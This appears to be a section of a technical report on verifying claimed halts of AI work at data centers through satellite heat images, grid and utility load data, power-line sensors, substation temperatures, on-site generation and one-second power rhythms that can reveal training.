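Diffusion plants and data centers both turn nearly all their electricity into heat, but the heat leaves by different routes. By Bernstein's equation, about 210 watts passed through each square meter of roof at Portsmouth on a 4 °C day. This was only about 3.5% of the plant's heat at full capacity, but it warmed the roof by 14 °C. If the air under a data center's roof is at 30 °C and modern insulation lets through 0.3 watts per square meter per degree, instead of Portsmouth's 5, the roof would be only about 0.5 °C warmer than the outside air on the same day. An identical roof on a warehouse heated to 20 °C would be about 0.3 °C warmer than the outside air. An observer should therefore check a data center's chillers or cooling towers, which correspond to the outflow pipes at Yongbyon, rather than its roof.

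Nuclear plants also produce material slowly enough for occasional satellite images to be useful. A diffusion plant making weapons-grade uranium needs two to three months to settle into steady production, and reactor fuel needs several weeks of irradiation before it contains a useful amount of plutonium. Bernstein could therefore consider five to ten clear images a year enough to catch a restart. A data center can start or stop AI workloads in seconds, and a single day of inference or training may be valuable. Suppose a site ran AI on one day in ten, chosen at random, and the observer got a usable image every 16 days. Even if the observer could always tell from an image whether the machines were running, the chance of having detected nothing would be 81% after two images and still about 9% after a year.

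After a shutdown, a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat, but this heat falls below 1% of full power within a day. Idle machines at the Example site, by contrast, would keep the load at no less than 30 MW, a quarter of its full level, for as long as they stayed on.

The most important difference is that heat would prove less about a data center than about a closed diffusion plant. A plant whose owner had declared it closed would have little innocent reason to stay hot for months. Zhang was less hopeful about monitoring plants from space if they could lawfully keep operating, because satellites could hardly distinguish weapons production from civilian production. He expected to rely mainly on inspectors at those plants. Bernstein also warned that thermal images at virtually any resolution could not detect rearranged stages inside a building. A data center that has stopped its AI work but still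 hosts websites or runs weather models resembles a lawfully operating plant.

Thermal images are most useful as a trigger for inspection, the role Bernstein proposed, if the operator has agreed to switch everything off. Chillers that are still warm days later would justify requesting an inspection. If the agreement lets the operator leave machines on or use them for other computing, warm chillers are no reason for suspicion, and the observer needs to measure how much power the site is drawing.

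## Grid and utility load data

Electrical measurements can show a site's power use far more precisely than heat or vapor can. Utilities and grid operators already record the power flowing to large customers, but the data they publish mostly cover whole regions. Records for individual data centers are usually private.

| Type of data | Typical interval | Who holds it | Could a rival state see it? |
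|---|---|---|---|
| Regional demand | 5 minutes to an hour | Public in the United States | Yes |
| Prices at grid nodes | 5 minutes | Public in most US markets | Yes |
| Flows on nearby power lines | 1 minute from commercial sensors | Sensor companies | By subscribing or placing its own sensors |
| Substation transformers | About 4 seconds | The utility | Only with cooperation or by spying |
| The customer's meter | 15 minutes to an hour | The utility and the site's operator | Only with cooperation or by spying |

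### Looking for one site in a region's demand

The US Energy Information Administration publishes hourly demand for each grid operator's area, along with the operator's day-ahead forecast. PJM and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, also publish figures for smaller zones. Foreign governments can download all of this data as easily as American researchers can.

An observer can look for a halt by comparing actual demand with a forecast based on the weather, the time of day and recent use. A drop much smaller than the usual forecast error will not stand out. In a region with 100,000 MW of demand, about PJM's level just before the July 2026 event, forecasts might typically be off by 2%, or 2,000 MW. Small areas are harder to forecast, so the error for a 5,000 MW zone might be 4%, or 200 MW. The table compares these assumed errors with the drops in load from halts at the Example site and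 at a campus that normally draws 1,000 MW and whose load falls by the same percentages.

| Halt | Drop in load | Compared with the region's error | Compared with the zone's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example site, machines idle with models loaded | 44 MW | 2% | 22% |
| Example site, machines off | 75 MW | 4% | 38% |
| 1 GW campus, machines idle with models loaded | 550 MW | 28% | 275% |
| 1 GW campus, machines off | 940 MW | 47% | 470% |

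Even a complete shutdown of the campus would change the region's total load by only half the size of an ordinary error. The zone's data would show a halt at the campus but not at the Example site.

Averaging over many days reduces the error only slowly. If daily errors were independent, an observer would need 36 days of data from before the campus shut down and 36 from after for the drop in load to be twice the error in the comparison. For the Example site, the same calculation gives more than 15 years. The observer would need even more data in practice, because errors tend to persist from one day to the next, as in a heat wave that lasts a week.

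Changes in demand elsewhere in the region can hide the shutdown of the Example site. If an afternoon is slightly warmer than forecast and air conditioning raises regional demand by 0.1%, the extra 100 MW more than offsets the drop from the shutdown. A neighboring data center that fills a new hall with servers can offset it permanently. This is a problem in northern Virginia, where Dominion Energy reports that contracted data center capacity has grown from 21.4 GW in July 2024 to 40.2 GW.

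A sudden drop is easier to detect than a gradual one. When a large load disappears, generators briefly produce more power than customers use, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (Hz). In July 2024, the loss of about 1,500 MW in Virginia raised it to 60.047 Hz. At the same ratio, a sudden shutdown would raise it by about 0.03 Hz at the campus and 0.002 Hz at the Example site. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so an observer could record the 0.03 Hz rise from a wall outlet several states away. But the observer could not tell from the reading where the load had been, and an operator that shut down over half an hour would give generators time to adjust.

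### Prices at single points on the grid

PJM and ERCOT also publish prices for thousands of nodes, the points where power plants, lines and large customers connect. In PJM, the price at each node has three parts, while ERCOT's prices leave out the last one:

node price = energy price + congestion cost + cost of losses

When a transmission line into an area is congested, the next megawatt has to come from a more expensive plant inside the area, so the local price rises. If a data center there halts its workloads, that could free up capacity on the line and bring the price down again. If no line is congested, a large site can shut down with almost no effect on the difference between its node's price and prices elsewhere.

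A single customer can be large enough to affect grid congestion. In *From Data Centers to Crypto Facilities*, Bennitt (2025) reports that one facility, Atlas Power, sharply raised congestion in several markets in 2023 and 2024. Bennitt works for Yes Energy, which sells data to electricity traders.

But other causes can produce the same price change. This is a problem even at Stargate Abilene, which should be one of the easier sites to detect because it has 824 MW of IT power (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*). The site sits at a natural bottleneck for power leaving windy West Texas, as Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* explains. If it uses some of that power before the bottleneck, a halt would leave more to export and push local prices down, but so would a windy night. Node prices can therefore support a finding from another source, but they are weak evidence on their own.

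### What the utility can see

Substation data exclude most of the region's other load. *Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis* (Ghosh, Luthra et al., 2026) describes Dominion's records for 46 transformers at 12 substations in northern Virginia, with readings about every four seconds. If no other customer shared the Example site's transformers, the utility would almost certainly notice a drop from 80 to 36 MW.

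A data center often shares a transformer with homes or other data centers, and it may draw from several transformers. Utilities also switch customers from one transformer to another, which can look like a halt on the first and new demand on the second. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing two summer days with no recorded switching. To distinguish switching from a real halt, an observer would need the switching log, or at least readings from every transformer that could supply the site.

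On the summer days, load on the transformers that seemed to serve data centers followed the temperature, with correlations of about 0.9. On two winter days, the correlation was close to zero and load varied at most about half as much over the day. A halt should therefore be easier to measure in winter, though the sample covers only four days. The researchers also had to infer what kind of customer each transformer served, because Dominion's engineers could not see the networks beyond it.

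The customer's meter excludes neighbors' electricity use because it records only what the site takes from the grid. But it can miss power generated on site, such as by the gas turbines at Abilene, which have an initial capacity of 360 MW according to Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects.

Utilities normally keep meter and substation readings confidential, and Koopmanschap and Barten list utility cooperation as a requirement for monitoring power use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a state without that cooperation could obtain grid data by espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. Readings that a utility provides willingly may be unreliable if the utility answers to the government whose claim the observer is testing.

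#### What China publishes

China regularly publishes electricity use for the whole country and for broad sectors of the economy. Xinhua's *China's power use up 6.1 pct in Jan-Feb period* (2026) gives 323.1 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) for services in the first two months of the year, up 8.3% from a year earlier. Shutting down the 1 GW campus for those two months would have reduced electricity use by about 1.3 billion kWh, or 0.4% of the sector's total. The sector's growth over the year was almost 20 times that amount.

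Officials sometimes give a narrower figure. In July 2026, Zhitongcaijing (2026), a financial news service, reported that the National Energy Administration had put electricity consumption by internet data services at 49.4 billion kWh. This figure is more useful to an observer, but it still combines AI data centers with every other kind.

Chinese electricity markets also produce more detailed data. The national disclosure rules, *电力市场信息披露基本规则*, require generators, grid companies and electricity users to post information on a shared platform, where it must stay available for at least two years. The rules also limit who may see each type of information. The Gansu provincial government's draft rules, *甘肃电力现货市场信息披露实施细则*, provide login accounts for regulators, government departments and market participants. A foreign observer therefore cannot count on having access to the same data as a Chinese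 electricity trader.

### Sensors outside the fence

An observer without the utility's help can measure the magnetic field around the power lines that supply a site. Staats, in *Apparatus and method for monitoring power and current flow*, a patent held by the data company Genscape, describes how this works. A sensor on the ground picks up the field, which is proportional to the current in the line. A second signal, such as the line's electric field or the voltage at an ordinary wall outlet, provides a reference for timing. Comparing the two reveals which way the power is flowing. Because the voltage of a transmission line hardly changes, the current then gives the power:

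power = √3 × voltage × current × power factor

The factor √3 comes from the line's three conductors. The power factor is the ratio of the power delivered to the most the current could deliver, and is usually close to 1 at a data center. If one 230-kilovolt line supplied the Example site, it would carry about 200 amperes during ordinary inference, 90 with the machines idle and models loaded, and 13 with the machines off.

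The sensor generally has to be within about 30 meters of the line horizontally, though up to 60 meters can work. It can run on a battery and a solar panel and send its readings over a cellular network. The observer needs to measure the flow on every line into the site and add up the results. Missing a line could make a busy site look halted, especially if the utility had just moved the load onto that line.

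Companies already sell frequent power-grid readings. Yes Energy's *Live Power* updates every 60 seconds and covers some hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that cloud companies use. The company's *60-Second Power Grid Monitoring Technology for Better Decisions* (2026) contrasts these readings with grid operators' public summaries, which give totals by region or fuel. Traders buy the data because one large plant or customer can move prices.

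Yes Energy says its readings are generally within 10% of a validated reference and within 1% at some sites. With a 10% error, a load of 36 MW could read as 32 to 40 MW, and a load of 42 MW as 38 to 46 MW. Because these ranges overlap, an observer might not be able to tell whether all the inference at the Example site has stopped or only half of it. A consistent error would not affect the percentage drop, but the observer would still need to know how much power the idle machines use.

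The main obstacle for a rival state is access to land beside the power lines. Genscape, an American company, monitored 14 transmission lines in Britain, according to WatersTechnology's *Genscape Brings Power Supply Monitoring Data to UK Market*, so the method can work abroad where the host country permits it. But a government hiding AI work would probably treat a foreign sensor beside its power lines as espionage.

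These sensors could also provide a direct test of the method. Yes Energy's *What Does a Hyperscale Data Center Really Look Like?* (July 2026) advertised a webinar with a possible first look at operating data from Stargate Abilene. An observer could compare such data with the hours of a known AI service outage. The operator would have to confirm that the site served the affected product, since a failed login system can make a chatbot unavailable while its data centers keep running other workloads.

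### Data centers that left the grid and kept running

An accurate reading of a data center's grid power can fall to zero while its computers keep working. One example is the loss of about 1,500 MW of load in Virginia on July 10, 2024. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the loss to a lightning arrester that failed on a 230-kilovolt line at about 7 p.m. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted at most 66 milliseconds and cut voltage in the area to between 25% and 40% of normal.

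The data centers' own controls, not utility equipment, moved all of the lost load to backup power. Many of those controls count voltage dips, and three dips within a minute typically make a site switch to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. Some sites also use diesel generators with heavy flywheels, and these usually need a manual transfer back to the grid.

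NERC does not report whether every server kept computing, but it explains that the controls exist to prevent equipment outages. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, says in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that in the usual case batteries take over, the generators receive a signal to start, and the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction." If these sites were running AI workloads, most of that work therefore probably continued.

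Large losses of data center load are no longer rare. According to NERC figures cited by Savalia, two in 2025 each exceeded 1,000 MW, and many more exceeded 100 MW. In the larger event of July 2026, grid voltage rose when the first data centers disconnected, and PJM says this caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. A data center can therefore disconnect because others nearby did.

An observer who sees a sudden drop in a data center's grid load should check whether other data centers in the area dropped at the same moment and whether the grid had a fault. If both happened, the site is more likely to have switched to backup power than to have stopped its workloads, at least until the drop has lasted longer than its generators could plausibly run.

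### Cutting power on request

Operators can also reduce their load deliberately while AI work continues. The Phoenix demonstration used software from Emerald AI to control 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that on May 1 and May 3, 2025, the software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours, taking 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up.

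The software did this by sorting jobs according to how much delay their users would accept. Some could lose no speed, while others could lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their average speed over three to six hours. The software could pause jobs, slow chips or give a job fewer GPUs. Real-time inference ran as normal, and the cuts came from training, fine-tuning and inference that could wait. In 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within its agreed limit.

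A newer trial in London went further. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* (2026) describes a test of 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs in more than 200 simulated grid events over five days in December 2025. The same software cut power by up to 40%, and some reductions lasted as long as 10 hours. In one case it shed 30% of the load in about 30 seconds. Critical work continued as normal, though the announcement does not report how much the other jobs slowed down. Nvidia lists further trials in Chicago, Virginia and Portland.

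If the Example site made the same cuts to its IT power during ordinary inference, its load would fall from 80 MW to 61 MW after a 25% cut and to 50 MW after a 40% cut. It would draw 36 MW with every machine idle and models loaded. An observer who knew the idle power only to within 15 MW could mistake the 40% cut for a complete halt.

These trials were much smaller than the Example site. At their rated 400 watts each, the Phoenix GPUs would draw about 0.1 MW in total. The Phoenix researchers measured power at the GPUs, so the percentage drop at a building's meter would probably have been smaller, because power use by cooling and other equipment would not have fallen proportionally. The companies that ran both trials have an interest in showing that AI sites can be flexible, since flexible sites may get grid connections sooner.

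Operators already plan to cut data center load on a large scale when the grid is strained. Google's *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* says the company's long-term contracts with US utilities include 1 GW of such reductions, made by limiting machine-learning work or shifting it elsewhere. A drop of a few hours on a hot afternoon or during a cold snap may therefore be a response to grid strain. Weeks of low load in mild weather would need another explanation, such as a real halt or long-term throttling.

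### Cryptocurrency mining after a ban

China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is a useful precedent because a government ordered a whole class of power-hungry computing to stop. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated China's share of bitcoin mining at about 75% in September 2019. The estimate fell to zero in July and August 2021, after the ban, then jumped to 22% in September and was 21% in January 2022.

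Miners are unlikely to have dismantled a fifth of the world's capacity and rebuilt it within two months. Cambridge based its estimates on the internet addresses from which miners connected to mining pools, groups that share the work and the rewards. It concluded that many miners had probably kept operating in secret and used foreign relay servers to hide their location. The zero was therefore largely a measurement error. An observer of AI work who relied on network traffic alone could make the same mistake. Relay servers would not have changed how much power the miners' machines drew.

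Utilities can find hidden mining by checking a feeder, the line that supplies a neighborhood, against its customers' meters:

unexplained load = feeder reading − sum of customers' meters − expected losses

A large remainder suggests that someone is bypassing a meter. Police have also found bitcoin mines by accident. In May 2021, officers in England's West Midlands raided an industrial unit they suspected was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 mining machines running on stolen electricity.

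The feeder check works because the utility wants to catch the customer. It would help less if the utility were protecting the site, or if the customer paid for all its power and lied about the use. Large sites are also easier to pick out than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centers in the world above 10 MW, so a utility could examine each one in its area. A load of 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses. If an operator halted a large site and spread the work over hundreds of small ones, load data would show a genuine drop at the large site and reveal little at the others.

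## Substations and on-site power plants

An observer who cannot get a utility's readings can still look at the equipment that carries the power, much of which stands outdoors. A US substation usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on top, according to Epoch AI, while in China and some other countries a rectangular building often covers the equipment and only the cables show.

The largest boxes are transformers, steel tanks of oil that hold an iron core and copper windings. Metal radiators along the sides release the oil's heat, and many have fans that start when the oil gets hot. Circuit breakers interrupt the current, and disconnect switches then open an air gap between two conductors. Power lines arrive on tall steel frames, and cables or lower lines continue to the buildings.

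A photograph of a substation's equipment indicates how much power the site could take from the grid. Stargate Abilene has a 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, and a 1 GW substation that looked complete in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. To judge how much power a substation is carrying, an observer needs to know the temperature of its transformers.

### Energized or loaded

A transformer is energized when it is connected to a live line, and loaded when power flows through it to a customer. The alternating voltage magnetizes and demagnetizes the core, which produces some heat even when no customer is using power. Load current also heats the windings, roughly in proportion to the square of the current, so halving the load cuts that heat by about three quarters.

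Engineers estimate the oil temperature with a formula from the loading guide of IEEE, an engineering society. *EV-EcoSim* (2024), a study of electric vehicle charging, uses a version of it, as does *IS 2026 (Part 7)* (2009), the Indian edition of an international standard. Once the temperature has settled, the oil at the top of the tank is warmer than the outside air by:

rise = rise at full load × [(1 + R × K²) ÷ (1 + R)]ⁿ

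K is the load as a fraction of the transformer's rating. R is the heat from the windings at full load divided by the heat from the core, and n depends on the type of cooling. For air-cooled power transformers, the Indian standard uses a full-load rise of 52 °C, an R of 6 and an n of 0.8 as examples. With a slightly higher full-load rise of 55 °C, the formula gives:

half load: 55 × (2.5 ÷ 7)^0.8 ≈ 24 °C

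one-fifth load: 55 × (1.24 ÷ 7)^0.8 ≈ 14 °C

energized with no load: 55 × (1 ÷ 7)^0.8 ≈ 12 °C

A warm transformer is therefore energized, but the site may not be using power. The last two results differ by only about 2 °C, so transformer heat is also a poor way to tell a small load from none.

Large sites usually have spare transformers so one failure does not shut the site down. If a spare shares the load, each transformer carries less current and its temperature changes less. The table compares a single 120 MW transformer at the Example site with two of that size sharing the load.

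| State of the Example site | Site load | Rise with one transformer | Rise with two sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full load | 120 MW | 55.0 °C | 24.1 °C |
| Ordinary inference | 80 MW | 32.8 °C | 17.4 °C |
| Half the inference stopped, freed servers off | 42 MW | 18.0 °C | 13.3 °C |
| All chips idle, models still loaded | 36 MW | 16.4 °C | 12.8 °C |
| All servers and network equipment off | 5 MW | 11.7 °C | 11.6 °C |
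| Transformers disconnected from the grid | 0 MW | 0 °C | 0 °C |

When the machines go from ordinary inference to idle, the single transformer cools by 16.4 °C and the shared ones by only 4.6 °C. An energized spare with no load is more helpful because it shows how warm an unloaded transformer is in the same weather.

A camera in orbit also measures the painted surface, which is cooler than the hottest oil. Suppose a transformer and its radiators cover 50 square meters, or about four of SatVu's thermal pixels. With HotSat-1's sensitivity of 2 °C, a change of 16 °C should be visible, but one of 4.6 °C might not be, because pixels at the edges also include cooler ground. In a Landsat pixel, even the 16 °C change would alter the reading by less than 0.1 °C.

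The formula is only approximate. *Data-Driven vs Traditional Approaches to Power Transformer's Top-Oil Temperature Estimation* (Tembo, Bragone and colleagues, 2025) compared its international version with 190 days of readings from a working transformer. Neural networks trained on the transformer's past temperatures made better predictions. The researchers did not know when the cooling fans had run and assumed they never did, which may explain some of the formula's error. An outside observer would not know when the fans ran either, and would have no oil readings to train a better model. Comparing the same transformer before and after a claimed halt is safer than calculating the load from a single temperature.

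The observer should also wait about a day, because oil temperature generally takes several hours to respond to a change in load, according to PJM's *Guide for Determination of Power Transformer Load Capability Ratings*. The Indian standard describes a test in which engineers cut a large transformer's load from 150% of its rating to 30%. Three and a half hours later, the oil should have been at 35.3 °C but was still at 46.8 °C. An observer who assumed the temperature had settled would have estimated the load at about 69% of the transformer's rating.

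### Warm electrical equipment at Yongbyon and Rockdale

38 North reported a warm switchyard at Yongbyon's light-water reactor, but the warmth alone could not prove that the reactor was running. Current warms a transformer whether the reactor is supplying power or drawing it to run its pumps.

If a data center with its own power plant halts its AI work and sells the electricity to the grid, the outgoing current may keep its substation warm even though its servers are off.

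SatVu's image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine also showed warm transformers. According to Lagonsin, the company said that close views can show which substations are running under load. By the formula, an energized transformer is about 12 °C warmer than the air even with no load, so warmth alone does not show that it is carrying load. SatVu would need to compare it with an unloaded transformer of the same design, or with load records.

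### Power that bypasses the grid

The Memphis data centers of xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes the chatbot Grok, provide some of the clearest evidence about on-site power. The first, Colossus 1, began operating in July 2024 with a reported capacity of 150 MW but only an 8 MW grid connection, which grew to 150 MW that November, according to DatacenterDynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center*. Until then, someone monitoring only the grid connection would have seen at most about 5% of the site's capacity in use, which is about the share that the Example site draws with every server off.

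Gas turbines supplied the rest. On April 9, 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which opposed the unpermitted turbines, obtained aerial photographs showing 35 of them. Days later, the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running. SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* describes a second flight on April 24 with a thermal camera, which found more than 30 running. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) puts the count at 33.

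This comes close to testing a claimed halt, because an official had said that particular machines were off and thermal images contradicted him. The images could not show how much power the turbines were making. SELC put the capacity of all 35 at 421 MW, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis*. That averages 12 MW each, so 33 turbines could have supplied up to about 400 MW, or much less if they were running below full power.

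A later flight provides some support for this way of counting turbines. In January 2026, a drone filmed 27 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power xAI's second data center, Colossus 2. Experts who examined the thermal footage for Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* found 15 running. Public records showed that at least 18 had run since November. The two figures are compatible because some turbines may have been off during the flight, but anyone relying on that flight alone would have underestimated how many were in use.

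*The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that the Southaven power plant had 69 temporary turbines by July 2026 and a capacity of about 1,775 MW. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts Colossus 2's IT power at 1,246 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the data center's full load would be about 1,500 to 1,740 MW, so the plant could in principle run all of it without the grid. The plant is across the state line from the data center, so an observer who ordered images of only the data center could miss it.

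Turbines can also go cold while AI workloads continue. After Colossus 1 began receiving 150 MW through a new substation, its operator started removing the turbines that had powered the first group of GPUs. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* explains that about half of the operating turbines would keep running to power a second group until another substation was ready. An observer watching only the turbines might have mistaken the change in power supply for a partial shutdown of the data center.

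SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research*, in a report from about December 2025, describes a drone survey of Stargate Abilene that found warm cooling equipment at both completed buildings but visible exhaust from only one of the ten on-site generators. The grid was therefore probably supplying most of the power. The one generator may have been running only for tests, since Epoch AI did not consider the power plant complete until March 2026.

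SynMax calls the warm cooling equipment "definitive evidence of live AI workloads" and treats cold equipment as a sign that machines are idle or offline. The survey supports the view that both buildings were using a lot of power, but idle servers would also have warmed the equipment.

### Heat, exhaust and fuel

An on-site gas plant can give off more heat than the data center it supplies. If a turbine turns 35% of the energy in its fuel into electricity, powering the Example site at full load takes 343 MW of gas. The other 223 MW becomes heat at the power plant, nearly twice the heat from the data center. Much of it leaves in exhaust at several hundred degrees, which heats the stacks and makes a running turbine easy to recognize in a drone's thermal images. Ordinary photographs are less reliable because burning natural gas produces little smoke.

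Fuel cells are harder to check because they produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without a flame or a tall, hot stack. Fuel cells powering the Example site at 55% efficiency would give off about 98 MW of heat, spread over rows of cabinets that could look like battery containers from above.

Batteries can replace grid power only temporarily. Satellite images from July 11, 2026 showed 720 battery containers at Colossus 2, according to Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026). The batteries could let the site run without grid power for four hours, although neither SpaceXAI nor Tesla, which makes them, has confirmed the count. If the Example site had enough storage to run at full load for four hours, it could run ordinary inference for six. Thermal images can show that a battery site is active, as SynMax reports of a 300 MW installation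 in Arizona, but batteries and their electronics warm up during both charging and discharging.

Gas deliveries can show fuel use over a longer period. The Example site's turbines would burn about 550,000 cubic meters of gas a day during ordinary inference and 250,000 with the machines idle and models loaded, assuming 35% efficiency and about 10 kWh of energy per cubic meter. Turbines are less efficient at partial load, so the actual drop would be smaller unless the operator shut some of them down.

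US pipelines that cross state lines must publish the volumes scheduled for delivery at each point, which could let an observer track a site that has its own delivery point. Pipelines that stay within Texas generally don't have to. S&P Global reports that Energy Transfer, a pipeline company, will use its Texas network to supply gas to an AI campus that generates power on site. Williams, another pipeline company, is building a line for its own power plant at a Meta data center in Utah. Enverus, which sells energy data, warns that gas used on site often does not appear in the market data that analysts follow. Published schedules show planned deliveries, which may differ from the amount of gas burned, and a delivery point may also serve other customers.

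### Disconnecting a site

Physically disconnecting a data center from the grid is stronger evidence of a halt than a low load, provided the site has no other power source except batteries. Once the batteries are empty, the servers cannot run at all, so an observer does not have to estimate idle power or consider whether a few thousand chips are still working.

The disconnection has to include every line into the site. If a 10 MW line for offices stayed connected, it could cover the Example site's fixed overhead and still power about 4,300 H100-equivalents with their cooling. Backup generators also have to be off or out of fuel. Diesel generators use roughly a quarter of a liter per kWh, so running ordinary inference on them would take about 480,000 liters a day, or 16 tanker trucks carrying 30,000 liters each. Deliveries on that scale would be hard to miss in frequent images.

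A satellite photograph is unlikely to show reliably whether a disconnect switch is open. At 230 kilovolts, the switch's moving arm may be two or three meters long but only a few centimeters thick, much narrower than a 30-centimeter pixel. A drone could see the gap, but the operator could close the switch again in less than a minute. Removing a transformer would be easier to confirm from orbit because it would leave an empty space several meters across. Putting the transformer back would also require heavy equipment.

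Thermal images could also help if the operator disconnected the transformers on the grid side. Within about a day, the transformers would cool to nearly air temperature, about 12 °C below an energized transformer with no load. A sharp image on a calm night could plausibly show that difference. If the operator instead cut the connection between the transformers and the building, the transformers would stay energized and warm. With two transformers at the Example site, they would be only 1.2 °C cooler than when every machine was idle with models loaded, too little for HotSat-1 to detect.

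Neither kind of image can show the switches or transformers inside a roofed substation. Some outdoor substations enclose their switches in metal pipes filled with insulating gas, so even a drone image taken from directly overhead could not show whether the switches were open. At such sites, confirming a disconnection would require an inspector or trusted instruments on the equipment.

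## Telling AI inference from other computing

A data center that has stopped running AI workloads may still draw power to host websites, mine cryptocurrency or model the weather. A single reading of its heat or electrical load cannot distinguish these uses from AI. A record of the load over time can show more, because changes over hours depend on when people want the computing done, and changes within a second depend on how the program runs.

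### Load over a day and a week

Inference for human users follows their waking hours. At the inference site that Vercellino and colleagues simulated, load rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was higher on weekdays than at weekends. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a similar curve, which peaked in the afternoon and dropped toward the idle level overnight. The curve is much clearer for a whole site than for a single server, because the servers' quick ups and downs mostly cancel out and leave the daily rhythm they share. In the Wilkins simulation, the standard deviation of the load (a measure of how much it varies) was 58% of the average for one server but 13% for all 240 together.

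If this rhythm disappeared on the day of a claimed halt and the load stayed low and flat, the change would support the claim. A continuing rhythm would not refute it, because the same people use websites, office software and video calls at the same hours. A site that stopped its AI work but kept its cloud customers would still be busier by day. Cooling also has a daily rhythm. If the Example site's cooling used 10 MW at night and 20 MW on a hot afternoon, the site's total load would swing by 10 MW even if its computing load were steady.

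Sites that train models can follow the working day as well, because people submit jobs while they are at work. For their simulated training and fine-tuning site, Vercellino and colleagues used job records from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Submissions rose after 8 a.m. and peaked after 4 p.m., and the load was highest on Thursday and Saturday evenings, which is probably a quirk of that laboratory. The table compares how uneven the two sites' loads were, using the highest load of the year divided by the average:

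| Average share of servers in use | Inference site | Training and fine-tuning site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.79 | 2.56 |
| 40% | 2.04 | 2.06 |
| 60% | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 80% | 1.21 | 1.24 |

From 40% upward, the two columns are almost the same. At 80%, the daily rhythm is faint at both sites because they often run out of free servers. The inference site turned away about 15% of its requests, and the average wait for a job at the training site was six and a half hours. Large scientific computers usually work through a queue too, so their load should also be fairly flat, apart from maintenance days and gaps between big jobs. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) has released the server measurements behind these simulations in its *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, which also includes examples of simulated whole-site loads that an observer could compare with a real record.

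A cryptocurrency mine runs the same kind of calculation day and night, regardless of user demand, so its load stays flat until electricity becomes too expensive. For example, a mine that earns $80 worth of bitcoin per megawatt-hour and pays the market price for electricity loses money whenever that price is above $80, and it can stop within minutes. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour and uses 1.2 kW, including cooling, earns about $1,700 per megawatt-hour, so its owner has little reason to stop at a price that would shut down the mine.

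An observer can compare a site's load with public electricity prices. A load that drops almost to zero in expensive hours and returns in cheap ones probably belongs to a cryptocurrency mine. A steady load is weaker evidence against a mine, since a mine with a fixed-price contract may keep running through a price spike. An AI site that cuts power to help the grid will also use less in expensive hours, but the cuts in the Phoenix and London trials were only 25–40%.

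#### Agents that work through the night

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement, can make inference look more like the other flat loads. They can keep working while their users sleep, when a chatbot is mostly idle. Wilkins and colleagues note that one finished request from an agent can trigger several more. In their model, this changes when requests arrive but not how much power a server needs to handle them. They did not measure or simulate an agent workload, so its effect on a site's daily curve is uncertain.

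Suppose the Example site's load varies by 15 MW either side of its 80 MW average when all the requests come from people. If agents working steadily around the clock did half of the inference instead, the variation would shrink to about 7.5 MW, only 2.5 MW more than cooling alone produced in the earlier example. An operator could flatten the load further by running less urgent work at night or by serving users in several time zones.

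Hourly data can identify a cryptocurrency mine that responds to prices, or show that a site's usual rhythm has changed. But neither a daily rhythm nor a flat load is enough to tell whether a site is running AI.

### The one-second rhythm of training

Faster measurements can reveal training. To train a large model, thousands of chips work in step. Each chip calculates how its share of the data should change the model, which takes a lot of power. The chips must then combine their results before starting the next round, and power falls while they communicate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses published measurements to model this cycle, with rounds lasting roughly 0.7 to 2 seconds. Power is high for 55–80% of each round and about 30% lower for the rest.

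Because the chips are in step, their swings add up. Suppose the Example site has 12,500 servers with eight chips each, and the power of each server swings by 2.4 kW. The total swing depends on whether the servers move together:

in step: 12,500 × 2.4 kW = 30 MW

out of step: √12,500 × 2.4 kW ≈ 0.27 MW

Servers that handle separate inference requests are mostly unsynchronized. Each one repeatedly generates the next piece of text for every request in progress, but its workload keeps changing as requests start and finish. At a site's meter, the combined load of thousands of such servers is nearly smooth.

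A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's fluctuation occurs at each frequency. Synchronized training repeats a cycle about once a second, which appears as a narrow line near 1 Hz. Inference produces no such line because its fluctuations are spread over a wide band, from 0.1 to 4 Hz in the simulation.

#### Following a line that moves

The line's frequency can drift because every round has to wait for the slowest chip, so one overheated GPU or congested network link can slow the whole job for seconds or hours. A detector that looks for a peak at a fixed frequency can miss the line when it drifts.

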